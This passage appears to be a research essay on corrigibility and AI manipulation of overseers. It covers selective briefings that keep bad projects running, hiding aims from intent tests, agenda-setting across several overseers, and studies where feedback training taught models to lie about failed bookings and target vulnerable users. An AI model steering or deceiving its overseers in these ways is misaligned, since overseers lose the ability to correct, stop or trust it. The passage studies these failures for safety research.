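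Designers would already need to know a great deal about the overseer's values to predict reliably which decision the overseer would endorse if informed, although Stuart Armstrong has claimed that strong forms of corrigibility require such knowledge anyway. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons to object when outsiders replace someone's choice with their own. The first is that the outsiders probably lack critical information that the person has, which would not apply to an AI with a perfect model of the overseer. The second is that manipulation deprives people of agency and fails to respect their autonomy, which would remain true however accurate the AI's predictions were.

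## Judging the AI by what it is trying to achieve

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) uses the example of a valet to argue that strong corrigibility requires knowing a person's true values. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah replied that we can judge an AI by its motives without first working out what the person truly wants.

### The valet and the photo albums

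Following Christiano, Armstrong takes corrigibility to mean, roughly, being helpful to a user and keeping them in control. In his example, an ageing billionaire is writing his will and asks his valet for the family photo albums to look through while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He doesn't have time to see them all, so the valet can sway the decision by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. Armstrong counts this as clear manipulation. A representative selection would be much better. Better still, the valet could ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on, then choose pictures that are both representative and relevant to that.

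Suppose, however, that the billionaire claims to care only about whether his grandnephews are kind, while the valet knows that he also values flattery. The billionaire would admit this if gently coaxed. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him, or whether the valet should choose pictures with flattery in mind if the billionaire never admits it. In a harder variant, the billionaire would tell the truth about himself only after the sort of conversation that people normally call manipulative.

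In another version, the billionaire is going senile and partly knows it. He wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he underestimates his decline and has a false picture of his younger self. The valet could try to keep control with the man as he is now, the man as he was, or the man he imagines he was. These three might leave the money to different people.

Finally, the billionaire might want to give his money to a good charity and ask the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could stress administrative costs, appeal to the billionaire's emotions, or direct him towards health, animals or economic development. The billionaire's ideas about charity are so vague that all of these fit his present values. The lessons therefore determine both where the money goes and what he will care about afterwards.

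### Methods and outcomes

Armstrong thinks an AI could plausibly learn to avoid many bad methods, such as tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. He argues that this would not be enough:

1. Suppose an AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation.
2. It could then lead a person to any conclusion without using a forbidden method, so no list of forbidden methods would be complete.
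3. A test of corrigibility must therefore compare what the person ends up believing, valuing or doing with some ideal version of that outcome.
4. To make the comparison, the AI has to work out the person's true values.

An AI that knew the person's values could pursue them directly, so corrigibility would add little. Armstrong accepts that the AI might need to know only a range of acceptable outcomes, or might know how the person's values depend on some fact without yet knowing the fact. He thinks that in either case it would still have done almost all the work of establishing those values.

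The first step assumes extraordinary powers of persuasion, but a weaker version of the problem arises without them. A ban on false statements, for example, doesn't stop the briefing AI from choosing a lenient test.

Armstrong expects moderate forms of corrigibility to be useful for AI advisers and tools. Indifference, for example, can remove some motives to manipulate. At best, he says, such techniques turn the AI's influence into a random walk instead of the pursuit of a goal. That would still be a large improvement. If each of 100 conversations moves a person's view by one unit, the total shift is 100 units when every move is in the same direction, but typically about 10 when the directions are random.

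### Asking the AI about its aim

In the discussion below *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined a useful concept of corrigibility, but he didn't think a definition had to rest on either surface behaviour or long-term outcomes. If an AI talks to him to make him value something without his knowledge, he objects to that aim, however pleasant the conversation is. He would ask the AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it said it was trying to make him believe X, he would explain that he didn't want it to influence his beliefs in ways he didn't currently endorse, and it would change its behaviour.

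The AI could lie, but Christiano considered that a more brazen failure of corrigibility. Further questions would probably reveal inconsistencies unless the AI told an elaborate set of lies. A series of such tests could therefore show whether the AI was behaving corrigibly or working hard to undermine people's understanding. Christiano hoped the boundary between these two cases would be clear, and thought the tests could provide a reasonable definition of corrigibility even if people didn't usually run them.

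In the briefing example, an AI rewarded when projects continue would truthfully answer that it wanted the project to continue. This answer would reveal the motive behind the selective briefing, even though the briefing contains no false statement and satisfies the vigilance requirement. But the AI would give the same answer whichever briefing it had chosen, so the overseer would learn that the AI had a stake in the decision, but not which projects were bad.

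Armstrong thought this version of corrigibility was better than others he had seen, but objected that truthful answers can easily mislead. For example, an AI valet that was steering the billionaire's will could say it was trying to let him write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified. Armstrong also thought the question would help little when the AI has to work out what someone wants, as in the charity case. A comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* adds that an AI might manipulate people into never asking the question, or arrange for someone else to ask it.

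Shah also bases corrigibility on motive. In his reply to Armstrong, he describes it as wanting to help people, combined with certain knowledge, such as knowing that one could be wrong about what they value. In the charity case, he would accept almost any of the lessons if the valet had no ulterior motive. If the valet urges the billionaire to focus on administrative costs, Shah calls this corrigible if the valet has noticed that the billionaire is very frugal, and incorrigible if the valet just finds charities easier to evaluate that way. Ideally, the valet would also describe the different ways in which the billionaire could be persuaded and ask which he would endorse.

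The two valets might use the same words, so the billionaire couldn't tell them apart by listening. Shah admits that corrigibility is hard to test in such cases. He thinks developers could instead train an AI in a way that gives them high confidence, though not proof, that its motives are good.

### Honest advice from a biased adviser

In the same discussion, Wei Dai described an AI that would pass Christiano's test. The AI openly tells the user that they probably ought to value X and offers to go through the most important arguments for and against. It is completely honest, but it gives too much weight to some kinds of moral argument and too little to others. It also tries to make its arguments easy to understand, which happens to make them very convincing. The user can ask many questions, receive honest answers and still end up wrongly convinced of X. Dai thought the same could happen with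 factual beliefs or plans.

He also asked whether the AI should defer to the user as they were at the start or as they are now. Christiano, like Harms, had described corrigibility as a basin of attraction, which relies on the user's corrections. But once the AI has convinced the user of X, the user no longer objects, so no correction brings the AI back to what the user originally wanted. If the AI instead defers to the current user, the basin moves whenever the user's views change, and the AI can help change them.

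Christiano chose the current user. He accepted that the AI, like anything else in the world, can change what the user values. He said the goal is for the AI to do so in the way the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than with ordinary reflection.

Dai worried that small errors in the AI's understanding of how users want their values to change could add up. An invented extension of the briefing example shows how. Suppose that each briefing is honest and welcome, and gives the overseer no reason to complain at the time, but makes bad projects seem 5% less bad than before. After eight briefings, the value the overseer assigns to a bad project has risen from −10 to about −6.63. An overseer who knows only the odds then values continuing at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6.63, or about +0.02. They would now continue every unexamined project, although at the beginning they would have stopped them all.

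Users may also have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, in which case the AI's own tendencies would largely determine how they change. Dai thought an AI should be at least as competent at moral philosophy as it is at science and persuasion.

Christiano agreed that these problems were worth listing but regarded them as separate from corrigibility and less urgent. He argued that an AI could understand the risk of drift and be cautious about irreversible commitments, as a person would, and that people who have to answer a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without an AI. He also found it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries had done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they do not endorse. Dai doubted that caution about values would work well if everything else was advancing very fast.

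These replies defend a narrower claim than the one Armstrong attacked. A test of motive can rule out an AI that pursues its own ends through the user, even when the user's true values are unknown. It can't guarantee that an honest adviser will leave the user with values they would have chosen by reflecting alone.

### An AI with no stake in the decision

A stricter proposal would prevent the AI from optimising at all for what a person ends up wanting or deciding. The AI would supply relevant information, which might change the person's mind, but it would not select the information to produce a particular change. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary ideas about manipulation well.

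Byrnes rejects it because he thinks advanced AI is most needed for discovering important truths, especially about AI alignment, and explaining them to people. He argues that an AI that didn't care what people believed after a discussion would be incomprehensible and unhelpful. He wants one more like a disagreeable nerd, who notices where listeners are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. Such an AI is optimising what people believe. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, Byrnes concludes that this optimisation also concerns what people will eventually want.

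The causally indifferent AI, which stays silent to save effort, supports his objection.

### Aiming at understanding but not at the decision

A comment on Byrnes's essay proposes an AI that tries to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments but doesn't try to change the conclusion they draw. If it found strong evidence that AI systems were misaligned, it would make sure people understood the evidence. If they dismissed it anyway because of some bias, the AI would not look for a way around the bias.

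We can test this in the briefing example by measuring understanding as the probability the overseer gives to the truth about a project. Suppose the AI's score is ten times the average of that probability, minus the earlier penalties for writing. If the AI stays silent, the overseer gives each project a 0.4 probability of being good, so the average is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. If the AI oversells and the overseer believes the briefing, they are certain about every project but right only half the time, so the average is 0.5.

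| Briefing | Average probability given to the truth | Writing cost | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.52 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Overselling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Full | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The AI gives the full briefing, and its score does not depend on whether the project continues. In this simple case, an AI can aim for the overseer to understand the project without aiming for a particular decision, although its designers need a reliable way to measure what the overseer understands.

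The two aims are harder to separate when the overseer can't take in everything. Suppose there are three considerations for the project and three against, and the overseer has time to understand only two. There are 15 possible pairs, and each adds the same amount to the overseer's understanding. Three pairs are entirely favourable and lead the overseer to continue the project, and three are entirely unfavourable and lead them to stop. An AI that chose at random would push towards each decision 20% of the time. An AI with even a slight preference for continuing could choose a favourable pair every time without reducing the overseer's understanding. The valet has the same freedom when he selects photographs. Rewarding an AI for the overseer's understanding therefore doesn't prevent manipulation unless the AI also has no preference about the decision, or has to follow some further rule, such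 as Armstrong's suggestion of a representative selection.

It can also be hard to tell confusion from disagreement. An overseer who stops a good project after a full briefing may have misread the briefing, in which case the AI should point out the mistake. Or they may have understood it and weighed the risks differently, in which case the AI should leave their decision alone. An AI that treated every disagreement as confusion would keep explaining until the overseer agreed.

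An AI that aims to help people understand may also be wrong about what it explains. Another commenter points out that a sincere conspiracy theorist wants listeners to understand too, and can't tell from the inside that their theory is wrong. Dai's honest but biased AI is in the same position.

Other comments suggest narrower rules. One would let AIs influence beliefs only in permitted ways, for instance by answering someone's question without considering how believing the answer would affect what happens next. An AI that helped developers write rules for its own behaviour could explain the relevant considerations, but could not frame them to get different rules. If it thought the rules would work badly, it could leave a note openly saying why. The commenter accepts that this restriction would make explanations somewhat worse.

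Another suggestion is to check whether the outcome depends on whom the AI is advising. Counsel leads different people to different conclusions, whereas a manipulative AI adapts its arguments so that everyone reaches the same one. For example, the usual overseer could be replaced by one with the opposite values, who wants only bad projects to continue. After full briefings, each project would continue under at most one of the two overseers. An AI that wanted projects to continue would oversell them to the first overseer and say nothing to the second, who continues every project when uninformed. Then 90% of projects would continue whichever overseer was in charge.

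This test detects manipulation without examining any single statement, but it isn't decisive. Good advice may lead sensible people to the same answer. An AI that likes two outcomes could also manipulate each listener towards whichever one they find easier to accept, so the result would still depend on the listener's preferences.

### Defining intent

To apply any of these tests, we need to say what it means for an AI to aim at an outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted as they did had the action made no difference to it. Formally, an agent that takes action a intends to affect a set of variables O if O belongs to some smallest set O′ for which

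EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed as it would be under a).

EU is the agent's expected utility, and the maximum is taken over a reference set of alternative actions, a′. The inequality means that if the variables in O′ were going to turn out the same way whatever the agent did, some alternative would be at least as good as a. The definition uses sets because an agent may have several reasons for an action. In one example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. He would still plant it if only one of them were going to die anyway, so a test that considered each death separately would imply that he intended neither.

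This definition identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, but not the values it intends them to take. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition, which counts an outcome as intended only if it is the best the agent could get.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) show in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that this addition can give the wrong answer. Suppose a recommender system gains when users watch its content, and gains most when a user falls asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the only watching it intends is by users who are asleep, which it can't bring about, and not the watching it chose content to prolong. Ward and colleagues instead define what it means to intend an outcome in particular circumstances. The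 system does so if guaranteeing the outcome in those circumstances would make some alternative policy just as good, and guaranteeing anything less would not. They prove that, under this definition, an agent intends only outcomes that its decision causes according to its own model of the world.

The selective briefing earns the AI 8, compared with 4 for a full briefing. The difference comes from the bad projects that look good, which make up 40% of all projects. If the overseer were certain to continue those projects anyway, a full briefing would also earn 8. By their definition, an AI that gives the selective briefing therefore intends the overseer to continue those bad projects when the alternative is a full briefing. When the alternative is silence, which earns 0, it also intends the overseer to continue the good projects.

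By contrast, the causally indifferent AI that oversells to save effort doesn't intend the overseer to continue. It would oversell even if the overseer's decision were fixed, because overselling would score 9.5 and a full briefing 9. The overseer's loss is a side effect, as when a man in one of Ward and colleagues' examples burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car. Ward and colleagues prove that intending an outcome requires the same causal chain as having an incentive to control it, and indifference methods cut that chain. The AI would therefore pass a test of intent even though it leaves the overseer with −1.

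The definition also doesn't separate good intentions from bad ones. An AI that shares the overseer's aims prefers a full briefing, worth 4, to silence, worth 0. It would be just as satisfied staying silent if the overseer were certain to continue the good projects, so under the definition it too intends to affect the decision. A rule against every such intention would forbid this AI's full briefing. A more lenient rule would have to specify which decisions an AI may aim at. The natural standard is what the overseer really wants, but applying it requires knowing what that is, and Armstrong said corrigibility would require the same knowledge.

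### Finding out what a model intends

Researchers can't easily inspect a model's picture of the world, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. An examiner guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition if the system would choose the best policy in every altered situation and would change its policy only when it strictly gains.

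The researchers tried the test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. When a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. This suggests that it intended the user to get medical help. In another case, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

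A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the extra sentence may have made it prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful.

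An examiner could test a briefing AI by telling it that the project will continue whatever the overseer decides. If the AI then stopped overselling, that would be evidence that it had oversold to keep the project going. However, an AI that recognised the test could carry on overselling to hide its aim.

Another approach is to use probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal states. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that probes can detect deception that the model doesn't put into words, but they can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. They would not detect deception in an adviser like the one Dai described, which believes its biased arguments.

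## Influence by current AI systems and the rules their developers set

An overseer's decision is a weak safeguard if the AI can easily change it. In text conversations, current AI systems change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Researchers have also measured manipulation directly and shown that training can produce it unintentionally.

### How far AI systems shift opinions and donations

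*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or one of six AI models, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with the effect of a chat about an unrelated subject.

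| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems therefore shifted opinions by about 13 or 14 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, on the researchers' main estimates, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments matched the average AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking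 to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

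This fading would do little to protect an overseer who decides right after a briefing. In the briefing example, the overseer starts with a 0.4 probability that the project is good and continues the project if that estimate rises above 0.5, so a shift of just over 10 percentage points is enough to change the decision. Agreement with a policy is not a probability estimate, but the comparison suggests that effects of this size could change close decisions.

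### Many claims, accurate or not

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

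Across human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, as their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

Overselling works only on an overseer who takes briefings at face value, and these results suggest that many people would, at least when talking to a stranger about public policy. The researchers also warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most, which complicates the case for a full briefing.

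Persuasion on this scale is not necessarily manipulation, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. Like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, they did not measure what participants would have thought after studying the issue, so the results can't show how much of the effect was manipulative by Tarsney's standard.

### Measuring manipulation directly

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three kinds of decision in the US, the UK and India. Participants gave an initial opinion on a public policy, or on a choice between two invented investment funds or two invented health supplements. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest discussed the choice with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to promote one option. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to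 deceive participants or invent misinformation.

The table covers participants who initially leaned against the promoted option. It gives the share who switched to it, calculated from the study's counts.

| Decision | After reading cards | After talking to Gemini, not told to manipulate | After talking to Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
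| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy and investment conversations, Gemini changed more minds than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate made no significant difference to how many people switched. The instruction did change Gemini's behaviour. In the policy conversations, the share of its responses containing at least one of eight manipulative techniques rose from 8.8% to 30.3%. Health supplements were the only topic on which Gemini changed significantly more minds when told to manipulate.

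The effects on actions were smaller. After a policy discussion with Gemini, 39–40% of participants agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. In the investment task, 60–62% staked part of a bonus on their chosen strategy after talking to Gemini, compared with 52% of those who read cards. The health conversations had no significant effect on what people did.

Some techniques may backfire. In conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, participants were less likely to move towards its position. They were more likely to change their beliefs when Gemini maligned some other group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and it may have used different techniques on people who were already harder to convince.

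A rule against these eight techniques could therefore prevent the harm inherent in them while leaving most of the AI's influence intact. This fits Armstrong's argument that a list of forbidden methods can't be complete. The rule would also be difficult to enforce, because the language model the researchers used to find the techniques agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones.

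### Conversations outside the laboratory

Experiments assign the AI a position to promote, but most chatbots people use aren't given one. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

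A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

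The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

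Claude itself rated the conversations, using four levels of severity. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, so it could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones.

The harm usually began with a user's request rather than with an AI promoting a position. Some users asked Claude to confirm what they already suspected, such as that someone was watching them, and it did. Others asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong and accepted its verdict. Sharma and colleagues regard relying on someone else's judgement as a problem only when the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their values.

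This pattern makes deference harder in a way the briefing example doesn't cover. An overseer who is unsure about a project might ask the AI what to do and adopt its answer. If the AI then obeys, it is following its own recommendation, even though it never tried to take the decision away from the overseer.

### How training can produce manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how a language model could learn to manipulate users from their feedback alone, without being instructed to. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its responses a thumbs up or thumbs down. Each round of training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of response that got a thumbs up and less likely to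 produce the kinds that got a thumbs down.

The researchers used four settings, and the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them within a few rounds:

- **Therapy.** Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of responses that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking travel.** The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking.
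- **Advice on risky actions.** Users were undecided about trying something harmful and gave better ratings later if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** Users preferred agreement, and the model learned to endorse even extreme opinions.

The booking assistant also sometimes avoided lying by discouraging users from travelling at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Its only goal was users' approval, whether or not they travelled. A user who gave up the trip would never discover the failed booking, and the assistant could then obey the decision to cancel.

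The model could also learn to manipulate selectively. In a version of the therapy setting where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise those users from details about their personality and gave the others appropriate advice. Training favours this because, if the other 98% reward sound advice, giving it to everyone earns approval 98% of the time, while a model that can tell the two groups apart earns approval every time. The behaviour is also easy to miss, since a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a targeted user.

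Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the manipulation by mixing in further safety training and by using other language models to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Both methods helped in some settings, but they sometimes led the model to learn subtler forms of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and offensive language.

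When the researchers gave the trained models a private space to reason, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the models argued for whatever behaviour training had rewarded. This is a problem for Christiano's proposal to ask an AI what it is trying to achieve, because a model that argues this way might describe its aim in well-meaning terms, and further questions might not reveal a plan to deceive.

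The simulated users may have been easier to exploit than real people, and the researchers acknowledge that their setting for risky advice was unrealistic. But Sharma and colleagues have since found a similar incentive in real feedback. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people prefer and supplies the reward in training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher, even though its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones.

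These findings show that training on approval could reward disempowering responses, but they do not show that Claude learned its behaviour this way. Such conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause, but it might be a change in who gives feedback. They also suggest that users' ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

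### What the developers' rules forbid

AI developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and some of the rules concern influence. OpenAI announced a since-revised version of its document, the Model Spec, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The company wanted its models to help users make their own best decisions. It called for "avoiding steering users with an agenda" and for models to try to understand users' goals, clarify their assumptions and give critical feedback.

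According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI's models may not steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting important perspectives, and developers who build on them may not present an AI as neutral while it secretly promotes an agenda.

Together, these rules cover most of the tests that researchers have proposed for manipulation. The rule about agendas concerns the AI's aim, the rule about emphasis and omission concerns its methods, and the rule for developers concerns disclosure. The goal of helping users reach their own best decisions is closest to a test based on what a person would endorse, but it doesn't specify how to identify those decisions.

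An AI that gives the selective briefing because it wants projects to continue is steering with an agenda. The causally indifferent AI has no such agenda when it oversells to save effort, so only a rule about accuracy or method would prohibit this. The rule about omission also does not fully cover the selective briefing. Maginative's example of that rule is a public debate such as climate policy, where an AI should give both the economic and the environmental arguments. A briefing AI could mention every kind of argument for and against a project and still choose a lenient test that hides whether this particular project is bad.

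The duty to give critical feedback goes further than shutdown instructability and causal indifference, which both allow silence.

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have and plays a large part in training it. Anthropic treats the document as "the final authority on how we want Claude to be and to behave", so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. An unofficial guide, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, groups several qualities under honesty, including being truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive and non-manipulative. Listing the last two separately makes sense because a selective briefing can manipulate an overseer without deceiving them.

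Giving a document final authority does not ensure that training follows it. In the 2024 experiments, a few rounds of user feedback overrode a model's earlier safety training. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not reliably favour the behaviour its developers wanted.

There is little evidence of how well models comply with their developers' rules. Maginative reports that OpenAI saw early improvement in how well its models followed the Model Spec and acknowledged that more work was needed, but without a rate, this doesn't show how often a model still steers people. The unofficial guide mentions an Anthropic evaluation called Constitutional Adherence, which is meant to reveal where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution. The study of 1.5 million conversations can't test compliance with the constitution because it used conversations from the month before Anthropic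 published that document, and the experiments with Gemini can't because they tested another company's model.

### Decisions about the AI itself

Participants in these four studies made decisions about public policy, donations, investments, health and their personal lives. None of the studies measured whether an AI could influence a person's decision to stop that AI. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI could persuade its auditors, but they did not test this.

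The experiments on user feedback come closest to testing whether a model can influence its own correction. The simulated users' ratings determined how training changed the model, so when the booking assistant lied to get a thumbs up, it also influenced that correction. But the users were rating a conversation and did not know they were overseeing training. Real overseers reviewing a model's behaviour would have more reason to be suspicious and might be able to check its records.

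Overseers might be harder to persuade than the people in these studies. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). An overseer can also take more than 14 minutes and consult colleagues. But an overseer may depend on the AI for most of what they know about its work, and may have come to trust it over many months.

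An experiment could measure how an AI system influences decisions about whether to stop it by giving people real authority to do so after it briefs them on its own performance. One group would receive briefings from a system whose score depended on continuing, and a second from a system with no such stake. A third group would see the full records and have time to study them. If the first group stopped the AI less often than the second, the difference would show the effect of the stake. Comparing both groups with the third would show whether the briefings had moved people towards or away from the decision they would make if informed.

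## What a well-defined notion of deference must satisfy, and whether one exists

To interpret an experiment on whether an AI's briefings affect decisions about stopping it, researchers would need to say which effects are compatible with deference. Every proposal so far answers this in a way that fails somewhere, and the failures suggest nine conditions for an adequate definition:

1. It must say whose decision counts and at what time. Armstrong's valet could serve the billionaire as he is now or as he was in his prime.
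2. It must separate counsel from manipulation. A ban on all influence would leave the overseer uninformed.
3. It must cover selective truth and silence. The selective briefing needs no false statement.
4. It must cover influence on values as well as beliefs. An AI can get bad projects continued by changing what the overseer wants, without misleading them about anything.
5. It must not require the AI to know the values that it defers in order to learn, as Carey and Everitt's algorithm does.
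6. It must let the AI protect the overseer from manipulation by others, which Harms's original baseline penalised.
7. It must hold over repeated interaction. A baseline that moves with the overseer hides slow manipulation.
8. It must be testable. Harms's formula depends on how people would act on values they don't have, which an examiner can't observe.
9. It must survive an AI that predicts people very well. An AI in an assistance game may stop asking once it can predict the answers.

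### Several overseers

Most of the proposals assume a single overseer, but a real system may answer to a team, a company and a regulator who want different things. Suppose three overseers judge projects by different standards. After a full briefing, each would approve 40% of projects, and their approvals are statistically independent. If the AI always has to ask the same overseer, 40% of projects continue.

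Now suppose the AI briefs everyone fully and obeys every decision, but can predict their answers and choose whom to ask. A project then stops only if all three would refuse it, which happens 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time. The other 78.4% of projects continue, nearly as many as under the selective briefing.

Designers can prevent this by naming the overseer in advance or by requiring a majority vote, which would approve about 35% of the projects. But a vote between more than two options gives the AI another way to steer if it sets the order of voting. Suppose the overseers have these preferences:

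| Overseer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Continue | Revise | Stop |
| Ben | Revise | Stop | Continue |
| Cleo | Stop | Continue | Revise |

Two of the three overseers prefer continuing the project to revising it, two prefer revising it to stopping it, and two prefer stopping it to continuing it. An AI that wants the project to continue can first call a vote between revising and stopping. Revising wins, and then loses to continuing. If the AI had started with a vote between continuing and revising, the same overseers would have stopped the project.

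The political theorist Steven Lukes treats control of the agenda as a form of power, alongside influencing people directly and shaping what they want. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* was surprised that the concepts it discusses mostly omit agenda-setting. An AI that decides which questions reach its overseers has this power even if it is completely honest about those questions.

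If a definition of deference specifies who the overseer is, it must also specify when to consult them. Byrnes suggests that people should ideally judge an interaction in advance, because a brainwashed person would be glad afterwards that it had happened. But someone who judges a philosophy course before taking it hasn't yet heard the arguments that might change their mind.

### Accurate corrections that mislead

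Another comment on the essay points out that an AI can steer someone who is already mistaken while only making their beliefs more accurate. Suppose an overseer thinks that a project will bring benefits of 10 and costs of 12, and plans to stop it. The true figures are 4 and 6, so stopping is the right decision. The AI corrects the overseer's estimate of the costs and says nothing about the benefits. The overseer now compares 10 with 6 and continues a project that loses 2.

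Common definitions of manipulation do not clearly cover this case. Smith and colleagues associate persuasion with reasons a person can consciously evaluate, and the corrected cost is such a reason. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from nudging, which changes how someone's options are arranged. Setting the order of a vote looks more like nudging than an attack on anyone's capacity to reason. A definition of deference therefore has to cover some influence that these definitions leave out.

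A formal measure can fail to distinguish manipulative from non-manipulative deference even when its author intends it to. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, Alexander Turner informally calls an AI corrigible if it lets itself be modified and does not manipulate the other player. His formal measure is the maximum possible mutual information between the human's policy and the AI's later policy. Mutual information is how much we learn about one thing by knowing another, measured in bits.

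In the briefing example, the AI's later policy is either to continue or to stop. Because the AI always obeys, it continues if the overseer's policy is to always say "continue" and stops if the policy is to always say "stop". If these two overseer policies are equally likely, the overseer's policy determines one full bit, the most a choice between two outcomes can carry. All four briefings therefore get the maximum score, because the measure depends on what the overseer *could* make the AI do, and a misleading briefing doesn't change that.

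### Changing plans and changing values

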